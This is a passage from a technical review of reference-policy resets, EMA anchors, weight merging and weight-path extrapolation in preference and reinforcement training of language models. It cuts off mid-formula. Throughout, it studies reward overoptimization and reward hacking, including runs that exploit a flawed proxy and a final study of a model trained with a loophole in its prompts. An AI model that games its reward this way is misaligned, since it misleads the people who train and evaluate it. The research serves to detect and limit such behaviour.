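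On the summarization task, the gradient penalty did not reproduce the effect of resets. Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with four penalty strengths, one run each. The best run had a win rate of 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the tuned fixed anchor and 78.1% with resets. A finer search over penalty strengths might narrow the gap, but if flatness were the main reason resets worked, penalizing the gradient should have recovered much more of the gain.

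### Moving the reference in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) applies both update rules to preference training on fixed data. It introduces Trust Region DPO and matching versions of IPO and of KTO, a related loss based on the psychology of gains and losses.

Gorbatovski and colleagues base their explanation on the DPO loss. If x is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−x), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.018 when x reaches 4. The curvature of the loss also shrinks as x grows. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which moves probability onto responses outside the data. The researchers suggest that a run gets stuck once this starts, because too little curvature remains to reverse the shift. Moving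 the reference policy to the current policy returns x to zero and restores the curvature.

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the toy experiment in which Rafailov and colleagues had seen DPO move probability onto sequences outside the data. On average over 100 seeds, both update rules made those sequences less likely and the preferred sequence more likely.

The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, trained on dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried several settings on the smallest model and chose τ = 0.6 for soft updates and an interval of 512 steps for hard resets. GPT-4 compared each method with its fixed-anchor counterpart on 500 prompts. Across three losses, three model sizes and two datasets, hard resets won more often than they lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, but soft updates did so in only 10 of 18. The standard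 error of the gap between wins and losses is about 4 percentage points, so chance could have reversed many of the individual results.

Some of the larger gains are hard to attribute to the method. The summarization data contained 73,396 pairs, which is about 573 steps at a batch size of 128. An interval of 512 steps therefore allows one reset, about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate has fallen to roughly an eighth of its peak. Yet with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the runs with a reset led by 14 points with IPO and 15 with KTO. A change that late seems unlikely to make so much difference, so variation between training runs probably contributed.

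The results also depended heavily on the settings. On the dialogue data, the 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model won 29.6% of comparisons and lost 51.0% when the reference policy was reset every 64 steps. KTO won 40.4% and lost 33.6% with resets every 512 steps, but won only 11.8% and lost 79.0% with resets every 1,024 steps.

To study overoptimization, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the methods at equal KL from the starting policy. They trained the smallest model on the dialogue data with several values of λ, and GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness. At low KL the methods scored about the same. As KL grew, the scores of fixed-anchor models began to fall, while those of moving-anchor models kept rising and reached a higher peak. At one matched KL, DPO with a moving anchor also gave higher probability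 than fixed-anchor DPO to both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data, so it had probably moved less probability onto other text.

That is the right comparison, and it suggests a better curve, not just a later stopping point. But the average ratings for DPO differed by less than one point across the whole plot, and they came from an AI judge scoring responses to a small set of prompts. Gorbatovski and colleagues themselves question how suitable such judges are.

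The gains were larger on AlpacaEval 2.0 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this time using soft updates with τ = 0.8 or resets every 32 steps. Starting from the base model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with resets. The DPO figures came from another team's paper, which used the same set-up. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, soft updates raised the raw win rate by 8.9 points but the length-controlled one by only 3.2, so much of the raw gain was probably due to longer answers.

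With τ = 0.6 or 0.8, the reference policy trails the trained policy by less than one step. The implicit reward should therefore stay near zero, and the weight of each preference pair should stay close to its initial value throughout training. Such a reference hardly restrains the policy. It may still help when the original penalty was too strong or the run too short, as with the undertrained models that extrapolation improved.

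### Why the two sets of DPO results differ

In the summarization experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, resetting the reference policy in DPO changed the gold win rate by −0.4, −1.4, +1.2 and +1.8 points on the four models. They speculate that DPO does not benefit from resets because it has no reward model, and therefore no sharp peaks in a learned reward for resets to avoid.

This explanation fits their GRPO results, but it would mean that moving the anchor can't reduce overoptimization in DPO. But Gorbatovski and colleagues found a reduction at equal KL, and Rafailov and colleagues had already shown that DPO overoptimizes without a reward model. The two teams that moved the anchor give nearly opposite reasons for doing so. Ackermann and colleagues want the policy to settle where the proxy objective is flat, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues want to restore curvature to the DPO loss.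 The proxy objective and the DPO loss are different functions, so both teams could be right, but neither team's account explains the other team's results.

The difference between online and offline training explains the contrast without appeal to sharpness. After a reset, GRPO trains on new responses that the policy generates and the reward model scores, while DPO trains on the same fixed pairs.

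The measurements may also conflict less than they seem to. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the clearest advantage at high KL, where ordinary DPO had begun to decline. A DPO run with a well-chosen λ may have stopped before that point, leaving little decline to correct. The improvement is also small, with 47% of direct comparisons won and 42% lost, and could easily disappear among changes of one or two points in either direction.

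### An EMA anchor when answers are checkable

EMA Policy Gradient, by Zhang and Ba, adds the soft update to GRPO. It combines an EMA anchor with a more precise estimate of the KL penalty, computed from the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position instead of only the sampled token.

Their stability condition limits ηλν to 2 − τ, so with a slow EMA (τ = 0.01) the limit is only half a percent lower than with a fixed anchor. The largest ν measures the policy's greatest sensitivity to movement in weight space. It can't exceed the average squared gradient norm of a response's log-probability, which gives a practical way to estimate a safe setting. However, the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, and the experiments used AdamW.

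In the first experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on 40,000 mathematics questions. Its mean accuracy on six tests was 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with EMA Policy Gradient. In the second, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2% over seven test sets, and replacing the fixed anchor with an EMA raised this to 34.8%. Adding the better KL estimate raised it to about 42%, so the anchor accounts for roughly a third of the gain. WARP, an earlier method with an EMA anchor, reached 10.6% on the same tests. Zhang and Ba attribute this low score to WARP's KL penalty, which applies to whole responses instead of individual tokens.

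The recommended anchor moves only 1% of the way toward the current weights every ten steps, so after 500 steps the starting weights still make up about 60% of it. The KL weight was only 0.001, but Zhang and Ba found that removing the penalty entirely could make training collapse.

Both experiments rewarded correct answers and then tested for correct answers. With a reward that matches the goal, a weaker constraint on the policy can help without doing harm. Neither experiment used a deliberately flawed reward or compared a proxy with a gold reward, so the results show that an EMA anchor can improve learning but not that it affects overoptimization.

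### A reference that follows too closely

Zhu and colleagues tested how quickly the reference policy should move when an image generator learns from a flawed reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, using a text-recognition program to compute the reward. With a fast-moving reference, the reward rose sooner, but the KL divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images turned into plain text on flat backgrounds, which earned a high reward but didn't match the rest of the prompt.

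Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the tilt towards high-reward outputs, which accumulates as the reference follows the policy, just as in the bandit. In their main text-drawing runs, they therefore lowered τ from 0.75 to 0.001 over about 150 steps and also used their second penalty towards the pretrained model. The model's text-recognition score rose from 0.59 to 0.92, while its score on ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, stayed at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, reached 0.97 on text recognition, but its ImageReward score fell to −0.81.

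The test of fast and slow references is better evidence than the comparison with DiffusionNFT, which differs in several ways besides the anchor. But the test doesn't show whether the slower reference would have produced equally poor images once it reached the same reward. Accumulated tilt predicts that it would, if both runs follow the same path.

### Which explanations fit

The image generation results agree with the bandit, but the summarization results contradict it. For Pythia 1B, resets gave higher gold reward at equal KL and at similar proxy reward. Neither a weaker penalty nor a faster run can therefore be the whole explanation, and resets must have led the policy along a different path.

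Flatness could explain the better path, but it probably isn't the main reason for the gain on the summarization task where resets did best. On that task, penalizing the gradient did worse than a tuned fixed anchor. The evidence for flatness comes from the measurements between resets and from the AI-judge runs, which show that the same penalty can limit reward hacking.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest another reason when they discuss the schedule that weakened λ. Resets keep the policy close to the good region it found in the previous interval, while a weak penalty towards the original model doesn't. This explanation doesn't require the region to be flat. It is also consistent with Huang and colleagues' bandit, in which resets allowed each round to use a penalty strong enough to protect good responses.

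The equations of Zhang and Ba suggest how a strong penalty could bend the path. Once the lag between policy and anchor has settled, the policy moves in each direction at a speed of

ητg / (τ + ηλν)

When ηλν is much larger than τ, this is approximately (τ/λ) · g/ν, which is the natural gradient. A hard reset with a strong penalty has a similar effect if the interval between resets is long enough for the policy to converge, because the policy ends up displaced from the anchor by about g/(λν) regardless of the optimizer. With a weak penalty towards a fixed anchor, the policy mostly follows the optimizer's own direction early in the run.

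This would explain why resets worked with a large λ and long intervals, and why no single weak penalty could replace them. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. It also doesn't imply that resets should always help, since in the three-response example the natural gradient had a lower gold reward than the ordinary gradient at the same KL. Whether the change of path helps may depend on which flaws the proxy has, which might be why the gains were large in summarization and inconsistent on AlpacaFarm.

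## Experiments that average weights or pull them back

Experimenters have also averaged the policy itself, by replacing its weights with a mean of earlier ones, merging separate runs, or moving it part of the way back to the starting model. The simplest alternative is early stopping. In the bandit, averaging two checkpoints could do no better than stopping at the right one, but a language model's training path is curved, and an average usually lies off it. To show that averaging beats early stopping, an experiment would need to find that the averaged model has a higher gold reward than an earlier checkpoint of the same run at equal KL. No published experiment appears to make exactly that comparison, but several come close.

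### Resetting the policy to its own average

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, built averaging into the training loop. Their method keeps a weight EMA θ̄ alongside the policy θ. Every n steps it makes two replacements, in this order:

θ ← θ̄
θ̄ ← θ₀

The method resets the policy to the average of its own weights, then resets that average to the initial model θ₀. With PPO, the value network keeps its weights, which helps the policy recover what it loses in the reset.

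The most informative test is a translation game. One model translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. After ordinary translation training, the two models learn together from pairs of French and German sentences, with no reference English. The French-to-English model can then drift from correct English as long as the German comes out right. Comparing its English with held-out translations measures this drift, so the English score works like a gold reward for the middle step. The English and German scores are both BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale up to 100. The table gives means over five seeds after 50,000 updates.

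| Method | Task score (French to German) | Fluency score (French to English) |
|---|---|---|
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Supervised translation mixed in | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept the fluency of the frozen model and lost only 0.3 points of task score. Comparing only final scores would be unfair to plain reinforcement learning, because fluency rose early in training before it fell, so Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted the best fluency each method achieved at each task score over the whole run. Elastic Reset had the highest fluency at every task score it reached. It had closely matched the baselines until its first reset at step 23,000, so their earlier checkpoints are a reasonable substitute for its own. Averaging therefore beat early stopping in this experiment,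 although at equal task score rather than equal KL.

The size of this effect is puzzling given the stated settings. With τ = 0.01, the average lags a steadily moving policy by 99 steps, so a reset after 23,000 steps should undo very little. Yet fluency jumped at the first reset and stayed above its old level after the task score recovered. Perhaps averaging removed random movement that had been damaging the English. The effect of the other replacement, restarting the average from θ₀, is even harder to explain. After 23,000 updates, θ₀ makes up about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the average, so the restart should change nothing. But in a film-review task with similar settings, leaving it out gave a worse result at high reward. Either the code updated the average less often than the paper describes, or some of the reported differences are noise.

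In the film-review task, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model completed reviews and earned reward from a classifier that scored how positive they were. Drift was measured by perplexity on real reviews, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. PPO with a KL penalty raised sentiment from 0.489 to 0.596 and perplexity from 32.45 to 33.45. Elastic Reset ended with sentiment at 0.611 and perplexity at 33.32. Both gaps between the methods are smaller than the standard errors. The curves over whole runs favored Elastic Reset more clearly, and even without a KL penalty it matched PPO's best curve. With PPO, larger penalties gave better curves but slower training, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty did not change gold reward at a given KL. But perplexity on real reviews measures what the model has forgotten, and is weak evidence of the quality of the reviews it writes.

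The largest test trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions, using a reward model trained on users' votes on Stack Exchange. PPO and Elastic Reset both used λ = 0.02. Averaged over three reward models with different random seeds, reward rose by 0.81 with PPO and 0.96 with Elastic Reset. The PPO model solved 7.8% of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 11.0% for both the Elastic Reset model and the starting model, a gap of about five problems.

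Noukhovitch and colleagues also plotted KL against reward during these runs. Elastic Reset matched PPO or did slightly worse at low reward, and did much better at high reward. This plot does include PPO's earlier checkpoints, but it shows proxy reward. Two of the three reward models in the final evaluation played no part in training, which gives some protection against exploits of a single model. But all three learned from the same votes and probably share many errors. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no gold reward model for any of the three tasks.

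### Merging separate runs

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) combined three kinds of averaging to train Gemma 7B, Google's open-weight model, as a conversational assistant. Each run uses an EMA of the policy as its KL anchor. The method then merges the models from several runs that began from the same starting model, and interpolates from the merged model back towards that starting model.

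The anchor experiment compared one EMA run with fixed-anchor runs at several KL weights (λ). With a fixed anchor, the proxy reward levelled off at about −0.62 for λ = 0.1 and about −0.46 for λ = 0.01. The EMA run, with λ = 0.1, reached a higher reward than either, but at low KL the fixed anchor with λ = 0.01 did just as well. This is what the bandit model predicts if a moving anchor mainly loosens the penalty. With no penalty, reward rose fastest, but KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps.

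The merging step uses spherical interpolation. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the displacements of two runs from their common start θ₀, and Ω the angle between them. At the midpoint, the formula simplifies to

θ = θ₀ + (δ₁ + δ₂) / (2 cos(Ω/2))

Ramé and colleagues apply the formula layer by layer. The two runs differed only in the order of their prompts, yet their displacements were nearly perpendicular. At 90°, the formula both averages the two models and extrapolates, placing the result 1.41 times as far from the start as the ordinary average.

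A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why combining runs can help. Suppose reward gain is proportional to displacement and KL to its square, and two perpendicular displacements of equal length each gain R at a KL of K. Their ordinary average still gains R, but at a KL of K/2. Going 1.41 times as far gains 1.41R at a KL of K. A single run on a straight path would have gained only 0.71R when its KL reached K/2, so early stopping can't reproduce the effect. The measurements fit this calculation. Ordinary averaging lowered KL, while spherical interpolation improved reward more and raised KL slightly.

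The calculation also applies to gold reward while it is still rising in proportion to displacement. Beyond the gold peak, the merged model's gold reward depends on which flaws the runs have learned to exploit. Merging dilutes an exploit that only one run has learned. But both runs train against the same reward model, so they may learn some of the same exploits, and those are likely to survive the merge.

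Interpolating back towards the start then produces a curve of models. Ramé and colleagues evaluated the original runs every 100 steps and found that the interpolated models had consistently higher reward than either run at the same KL. Merging up to five runs raised the curve further. Longer training improved reward even at low KL, as long as the models were then interpolated further back. Averaging therefore beat earlier checkpoints at equal KL, but only on proxy reward.

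That leaves the main question open, because more proxy reward at equal KL doesn't always mean more gold reward, as the penalized PPO runs of Gao and colleagues showed. Ramé and colleagues couldn't check for this because they used the largest reward model available and had no stronger one to serve as a gold standard. They warn that their reward model reflects human preferences accurately only at low KL.

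They repeated the whole procedure five times, each time starting from a model 30% of the way from the previous starting model to the merged one. Proxy reward at a given KL improved in every round, though by less in later ones. They also compared answers to held-out prompts side by side with those of three other models. An answer scored 1.5 points if it was "much better", 1 if "better" and 0.5 if "slightly better", and losses scored negative points.

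| Model | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, as released | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Single run, EMA anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

After the first round of WARP, the merged model scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher than a single run. This is evidence beyond the proxy reward that the merged model was better, but an earlier checkpoint of the single run might have scored as well, and Ramé and colleagues don't report one. After round 3, the scores stopped improving while proxy reward still rose. That could be the start of overoptimization, but drops of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to show that quality was falling.

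The round-3 model also beat the released Gemma on six standard benchmarks, for example by 66.8% to 55.6% on GSM8K. The released model came from a different training process, so averaging may not explain the difference. Five rounds of WARP with two runs each took 66,000 training steps, about seven times as many as a single run of 9,000, although the final model takes no more compute to use.

### Interpolation against early stopping

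Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) make a more direct comparison with early stopping in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. The "alignment tax" is the loss of existing skills during preference training. They trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA to be helpful and harmless by repeatedly sampling several responses to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. As reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then declined.

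Lin and colleagues compared early stopping, penalties on weight changes, low-rank updates, distillation from the starting model, a moving average modeled on Elastic Reset, and simple interpolation between the starting and final weights. Interpolation gave a better trade-off between reward and retained skill than nearly all the other methods.

When Lin and colleagues interpolated only the lowest 8 of the 26 layers back towards their starting weights, both reward and benchmark scores improved. If reward was still rising at the end of training, no earlier checkpoint could have matched this, because all of them had lower reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that both kinds of task share features in the low layers, such as representations of words, and that averaging makes these features more diverse. They then chose a separate interpolation factor for each third of the network, which further improved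 the trade-off between reward and benchmark scores.

Most of these comparisons measured the same reward that training maximized. Benchmarks test skills separately, but a model could keep its French skills and still learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In an outside test, GPT-4 compared answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. The version with separate factors raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, from 8.1% to 9.3%. That gain equals about ten of the 805 prompts, so it could be due to chance.

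Early stopping is also a stronger baseline when the stopping point is based on something better than a fixed step count. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judged the stopped model better than one trained with a KL penalty. An averaging method that beats the final checkpoint or a KL-penalized run may therefore still do worse than well-timed early stopping.

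### Restarting under a gold reward

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested interpolated weights with a proper gold reward. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses from the current policy to 1,000 instructions. A new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model trained on these labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. Most configurations had eight random seeds. The KL weight was only 0.0001, so the penalty barely constrained the policy. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative.

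The experiment compared three starting points for the policy in each new round: the original base model, the latest policy, and an interpolation between the previous round's initial and final policies, as in WARP. Restarting from the base model was the most robust. When the proxy reward model was trained on preference data from all rounds, restarting from the base model produced a curve of gold reward against KL that no other choice improved on.

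When training restarted from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in round 2 and never recovered, and its mean gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. This happened even though the new proxies were trained on that policy's responses and should have penalized its old exploits. Restarts from the base model improved in every round with the same method of sampling preference data, so the sampling method did not cause the failure. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that after so much training, the policy's responses varied too little for it to find better ones.

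This contrasts with the summarization experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, where training also continued from the latest policy after each reset, but gold reward improved. The KL weight there was 0.2 or more, so each interval began from a policy that had not moved far from the last good one. A new anchor seems to help little once the policy has collapsed.

Interpolation gave results between those of the other two starting points. Average gold reward rose steadily from round to round, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover, and gold reward stayed below that of restarts from the base model. The three-response bandit suggests why pulling back by a fixed fraction sometimes fails. Halving the displacement returns a policy at s = 4 to near the gold peak, but it moves a policy at s = 10 only to s = 5, where gold reward is still negative.

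With a larger proxy of 160 million parameters, interpolation did much better. Wolf and colleagues think this is partly because larger proxies lead to milder overoptimization, which leaves safer policies to interpolate from. They suggest that interpolation might match the base model with more rounds, and stress the value of early stopping for any start other than the base model. They did not compare the interpolated start with an earlier checkpoint from the same round at equal KL. Since they measured gold reward every 300 steps, that comparison would have needed little extra work.

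WARM, a 2024 method from many of the researchers behind WARP, averages the weights of several reward models instead of several policies. This changes the proxy r, and with it the optimum π_ref · exp(r/λ) and the gold-KL curve, whichever optimizer is used. The learning rate, momentum and step length stay the same, so any benefit comes from a more accurate proxy and not from faster or slower optimization. Wolf and colleagues also averaged the proxies from successive rounds and scored the resulting policies with the gold model. By round 4 these policies were much better than those of round 1, but except for some difference at middling KL, they were not significantly better than policies trained on the latest proxy alone. Training one proxy on all the preference data worked better than averaging. The proxies they averaged had been trained on responses from quite different policies, which may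 be why the experiments didn't reproduce WARM's advantage over ensembles that keep the reward models separate.

### Averaging the reference across rounds of DPO

An average can also serve as the reference policy while the trained policy itself is not averaged. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) used the mean of two separately fine-tuned models as a fixed reference for PPO. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the results to ordinary PPO's in 50.7% to 57.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half. They used a KL weight of 0.01 with the averaged reference and 0.2 with the ordinary one. With the ordinary reference, a weight of 0.01 produced gibberish. They didn't test earlier PPO checkpoints at equal KL.

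Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, applied the idea to iterative DPO. Their method merges the policies from all rounds so far, including the starting model, and uses the result as the reference instead of the latest policy. It learns each policy's weight in the merger by making the merged model favor preferred responses over rejected ones. An extra term rewards spreading the weight over several policies.

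They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on conversations about being helpful. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model called UltraRM ranked them, and 10% of the preferences were reversed at random. UltraRM also supplied the gold reward. Because the gold model labelled the training data, as in the design of Gao and colleagues, its scores can show harm from the flipped labels but not from UltraRM's own mistakes. GPT-4.1 Nano separately compared each policy's responses with the starting model's. After the first round, which doesn't depend on the choice of later references, the win rate was 56.8% and the gold reward was 0.613.

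| Reference for later rounds | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Gold reward, round 2 | Gold reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 61.5% | 59.7% | 0.621 | 0.589 |
| Simple average | 62.4% | 63.7% | 0.643 | 0.629 |
| Learned average | 62.9% | 68.4% | 0.671 | 0.681 |

Win rate and gold reward both rose and then fell when the latest policy was the reference, but both kept rising with the learned average. With the simple average, win rate rose in round 3 while gold reward fell.

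The late decline depended on the flipped labels. Without them, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round, from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%. The learned average still did better, reaching 70.8%, so it must do more than prevent the decline. With half the labels flipped, the model didn't learn much under either method.

Fu and Xue also report that ordinary iterative DPO became unstable when 30% of the labels were wrong. The gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses rose and fell during training, whereas with the learned average it kept widening. A steadily widening gap is only weak evidence of quality, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward predicts the win rate poorly.

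One of their tests separates the effect of averaging from that of picking a good checkpoint. Without the term that spreads weight across past policies, nearly all the weight went to a single policy, and the final win rate was 63.0%. The win rate was 68.4% with a moderate setting of that term and 64.8% with a setting that made the weights almost equal. A suitable mixture of past policies therefore made a better reference than a single one.

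It is less clear whether averaging the reference also gives a better final model than early stopping. The natural early stop for ordinary iterative DPO is round 2. The round-3 policy trained with the learned average beat that checkpoint by 6.9 points in win rate and 0.060 in gold reward, but the one trained with the simple average beat it by only 2.2 points and 0.008. Fu and Xue did not report KL for any of these policies. A reference that includes older models holds the policy closer to its start, so the averaged runs may have moved more slowly along much the same reward-KL curve. Plotting checkpoints from within each round against KL would show whether ordinary DPO passed through an equally good policy.

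## Observations of weight paths during training

Extrapolating a run's weights makes sense only if training would have kept moving them in roughly the same direction, and saved checkpoints can show whether it did. In RLVR with correct rewards, weights have moved steadily enough for researchers to predict later checkpoints from early ones. Much less is known about weight paths under flawed rewards. In one small study, a run that learned to hack its reward turned away from its early direction more sharply than a clean run did.

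### How straight the paths are

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training, leaving out weights that never changed. It measured the fit by R², the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for. In a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the median R² was 0.845. Across twelve reinforcement learning runs, which covered three algorithms and models of up to 32 billion parameters, the medians ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. For supervised fine-tuning, the median was 0.43.

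Outputs changed almost as steadily. The researchers computed the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to every token in a fixed set of solutions written by the starting model. The median R² was again between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely.

Even a weight on a random walk, with no overall direction, would have an average R² of about 0.44. The result for supervised fine-tuning is no higher than that, while the reinforcement learning results are well above it.

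The paths were also straight under SGD without momentum, with a median R² of 0.81, so momentum doesn't explain them. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise. Single gradients had a correlation of less than 0.03 with the run's main direction, but over many steps the noise largely cancels and the patterns common to successful responses remain. Adding random sign flips to the supervised loss raised its median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. They also prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to one fixed direction, which raises the log-probability of responses that were already successful at the start. The proof assumes that the weights move only a little and that each response's gradient hardly changes.

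The low correlation suggests how long an optimizer must average gradients to pick out the main direction. If the noise in successive gradients is independent, the cosine between that direction and a normalized momentum average is at most about 0.13 at μ = 0.9, 0.39 at μ = 0.99 and 0.80 at μ = 0.999. This rough calculation fits the earlier GRPO results, in which only values of μ very close to 1 clearly raised accuracy.

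### One direction for each weight matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied the total change ΔW that reinforcement learning makes to a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and σ is the size of the term. They kept only the largest term, a rank-1 matrix, and rescaled it to the size of the full change. The resulting models retained 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. The weight changes from supervised fine-tuning and distillation didn't have this property.

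RELEX, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, introduced, uses one direction for the whole path. For each weight matrix, it lists the changes from the starting weights W₀ at every observed step and finds the single direction V that best accounts for all of them. It then fits a line to the position c along that direction and extends it:

cₜ ≈ at + b
Ŵ_T = W₀ + (aT + b) V

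The line fitted c with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. This is weaker evidence of a real trend than it sounds, because the method chooses V to capture as much of the movement as possible. In a random walk with millions of dimensions, the position along the best direction traces a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96. That direction would account for 84% of the variance in the first five directions, close to the 81% that Wei and colleagues report for a representative matrix. The predicted models work, which is better evidence of a real trend.

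Three models were trained on the MATH problem set for 500 steps with GRPO. RELEX used the first 15% of the steps for the two smaller models and the first 20% for the largest. The table compares RELEX with full training and with a line through just two checkpoints. Each entry gives percent accuracy on MATH and, after the slash, mean accuracy over MATH and five mathematics competitions.

| Model | Before training | Full training | Two checkpoints | RELEX |
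|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 / 19.1 | 71.5 / 28.4 | 70.4 / 28.3 | 71.6 / 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 / 26.2 | 85.5 / 42.3 | 82.8 / 40.3 | 85.6 / 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 / 30.8 | 88.5 / 47.1 | 87.2 / 43.7 | 87.4 / 46.2 |

Accuracy was slightly lower with five or ten directions than with one. Wei and colleagues conclude that the other directions contain mostly noise, which extrapolation amplifies.

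Other results suggest that those directions matter. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026), training replaced the accumulated weight change with its rank-1 part every ten steps. Training reward ended well below that of ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower, so the discarded movement had mainly improved performance on the training problems. The rank-1 part kept most of the gain in reasoning, but scores on a safety benchmark fell.

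### How far ahead a line can reach

Extending the line from the weights at step 0 through those at step 300 improved accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition up to about step 900 (α = 3), and lowered it beyond that. The reward was correct, so this decline isn't overoptimization. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute it to small errors in the estimated direction, which grow with distance.

They reduced these errors by alternating 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones. This schedule reached 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100, a 6.1-fold speedup. Alternating 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps reached 40% accuracy only 1.6 times as fast as ordinary training. Raising the learning rate tenfold instead cut accuracy from 42% to 32%, so taking much longer steps did not reproduce the benefit of extrapolation, though a smaller increase might have worked better.

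Extrapolating logits gave a mean score of 46.7% on four tests, compared with 44.8% for the trained model. An earlier checkpoint might have matched the extrapolated result. The trained model scored 17.9% on the coding test, while ordinary checkpoints scored 27% to 29% in another comparison from the same study.

RELEX can fail badly at long range. The next table shows its MATH accuracy at three target steps, for different numbers of observed steps.

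| Model | Steps observed | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

The paper's abstract describes continued improvement when extrapolating from 50 steps to 1,000, but for Qwen3-8B that setting gave an accuracy far below the untrained model's. Observing more steps helped Qwen3-8B but hurt Qwen3-4B. Wei and colleagues advise checking the observation window for each model, but someone with only a flawed proxy may not have the evaluations needed to do this. They tested only Qwen models trained with GRPO on mathematics.

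Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, dispute that the path is linear. They fitted lines to the rank-1 parts of the first ten checkpoints and predicted the next five. For more than half of the parameters, the prediction was worse than using the average of the later values. This is a hard test because the values vary little over such a short stretch, but it shows that a line can fit earlier checkpoints well and still predict individual weights poorly.

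### The turn in a hacking run

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions of weight changes in clean and hacking runs. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompts. For each weight matrix, they took the total change by step 20 and by step 80 and found the leading vector u of each change, which describes how it affects the matrix's output. They computed the cosine between the two vectors, where 1 means the direction did not change.

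In the clean run, the cosine averaged about 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix. In the hacking run it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. The change at step 80 includes the change at step 20, so the updates after step 20 must have changed direction more than these figures suggest.

They next tried to prevent the turn. A short period of supervised training on clean data supplied K trusted output directions, the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient G with

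G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

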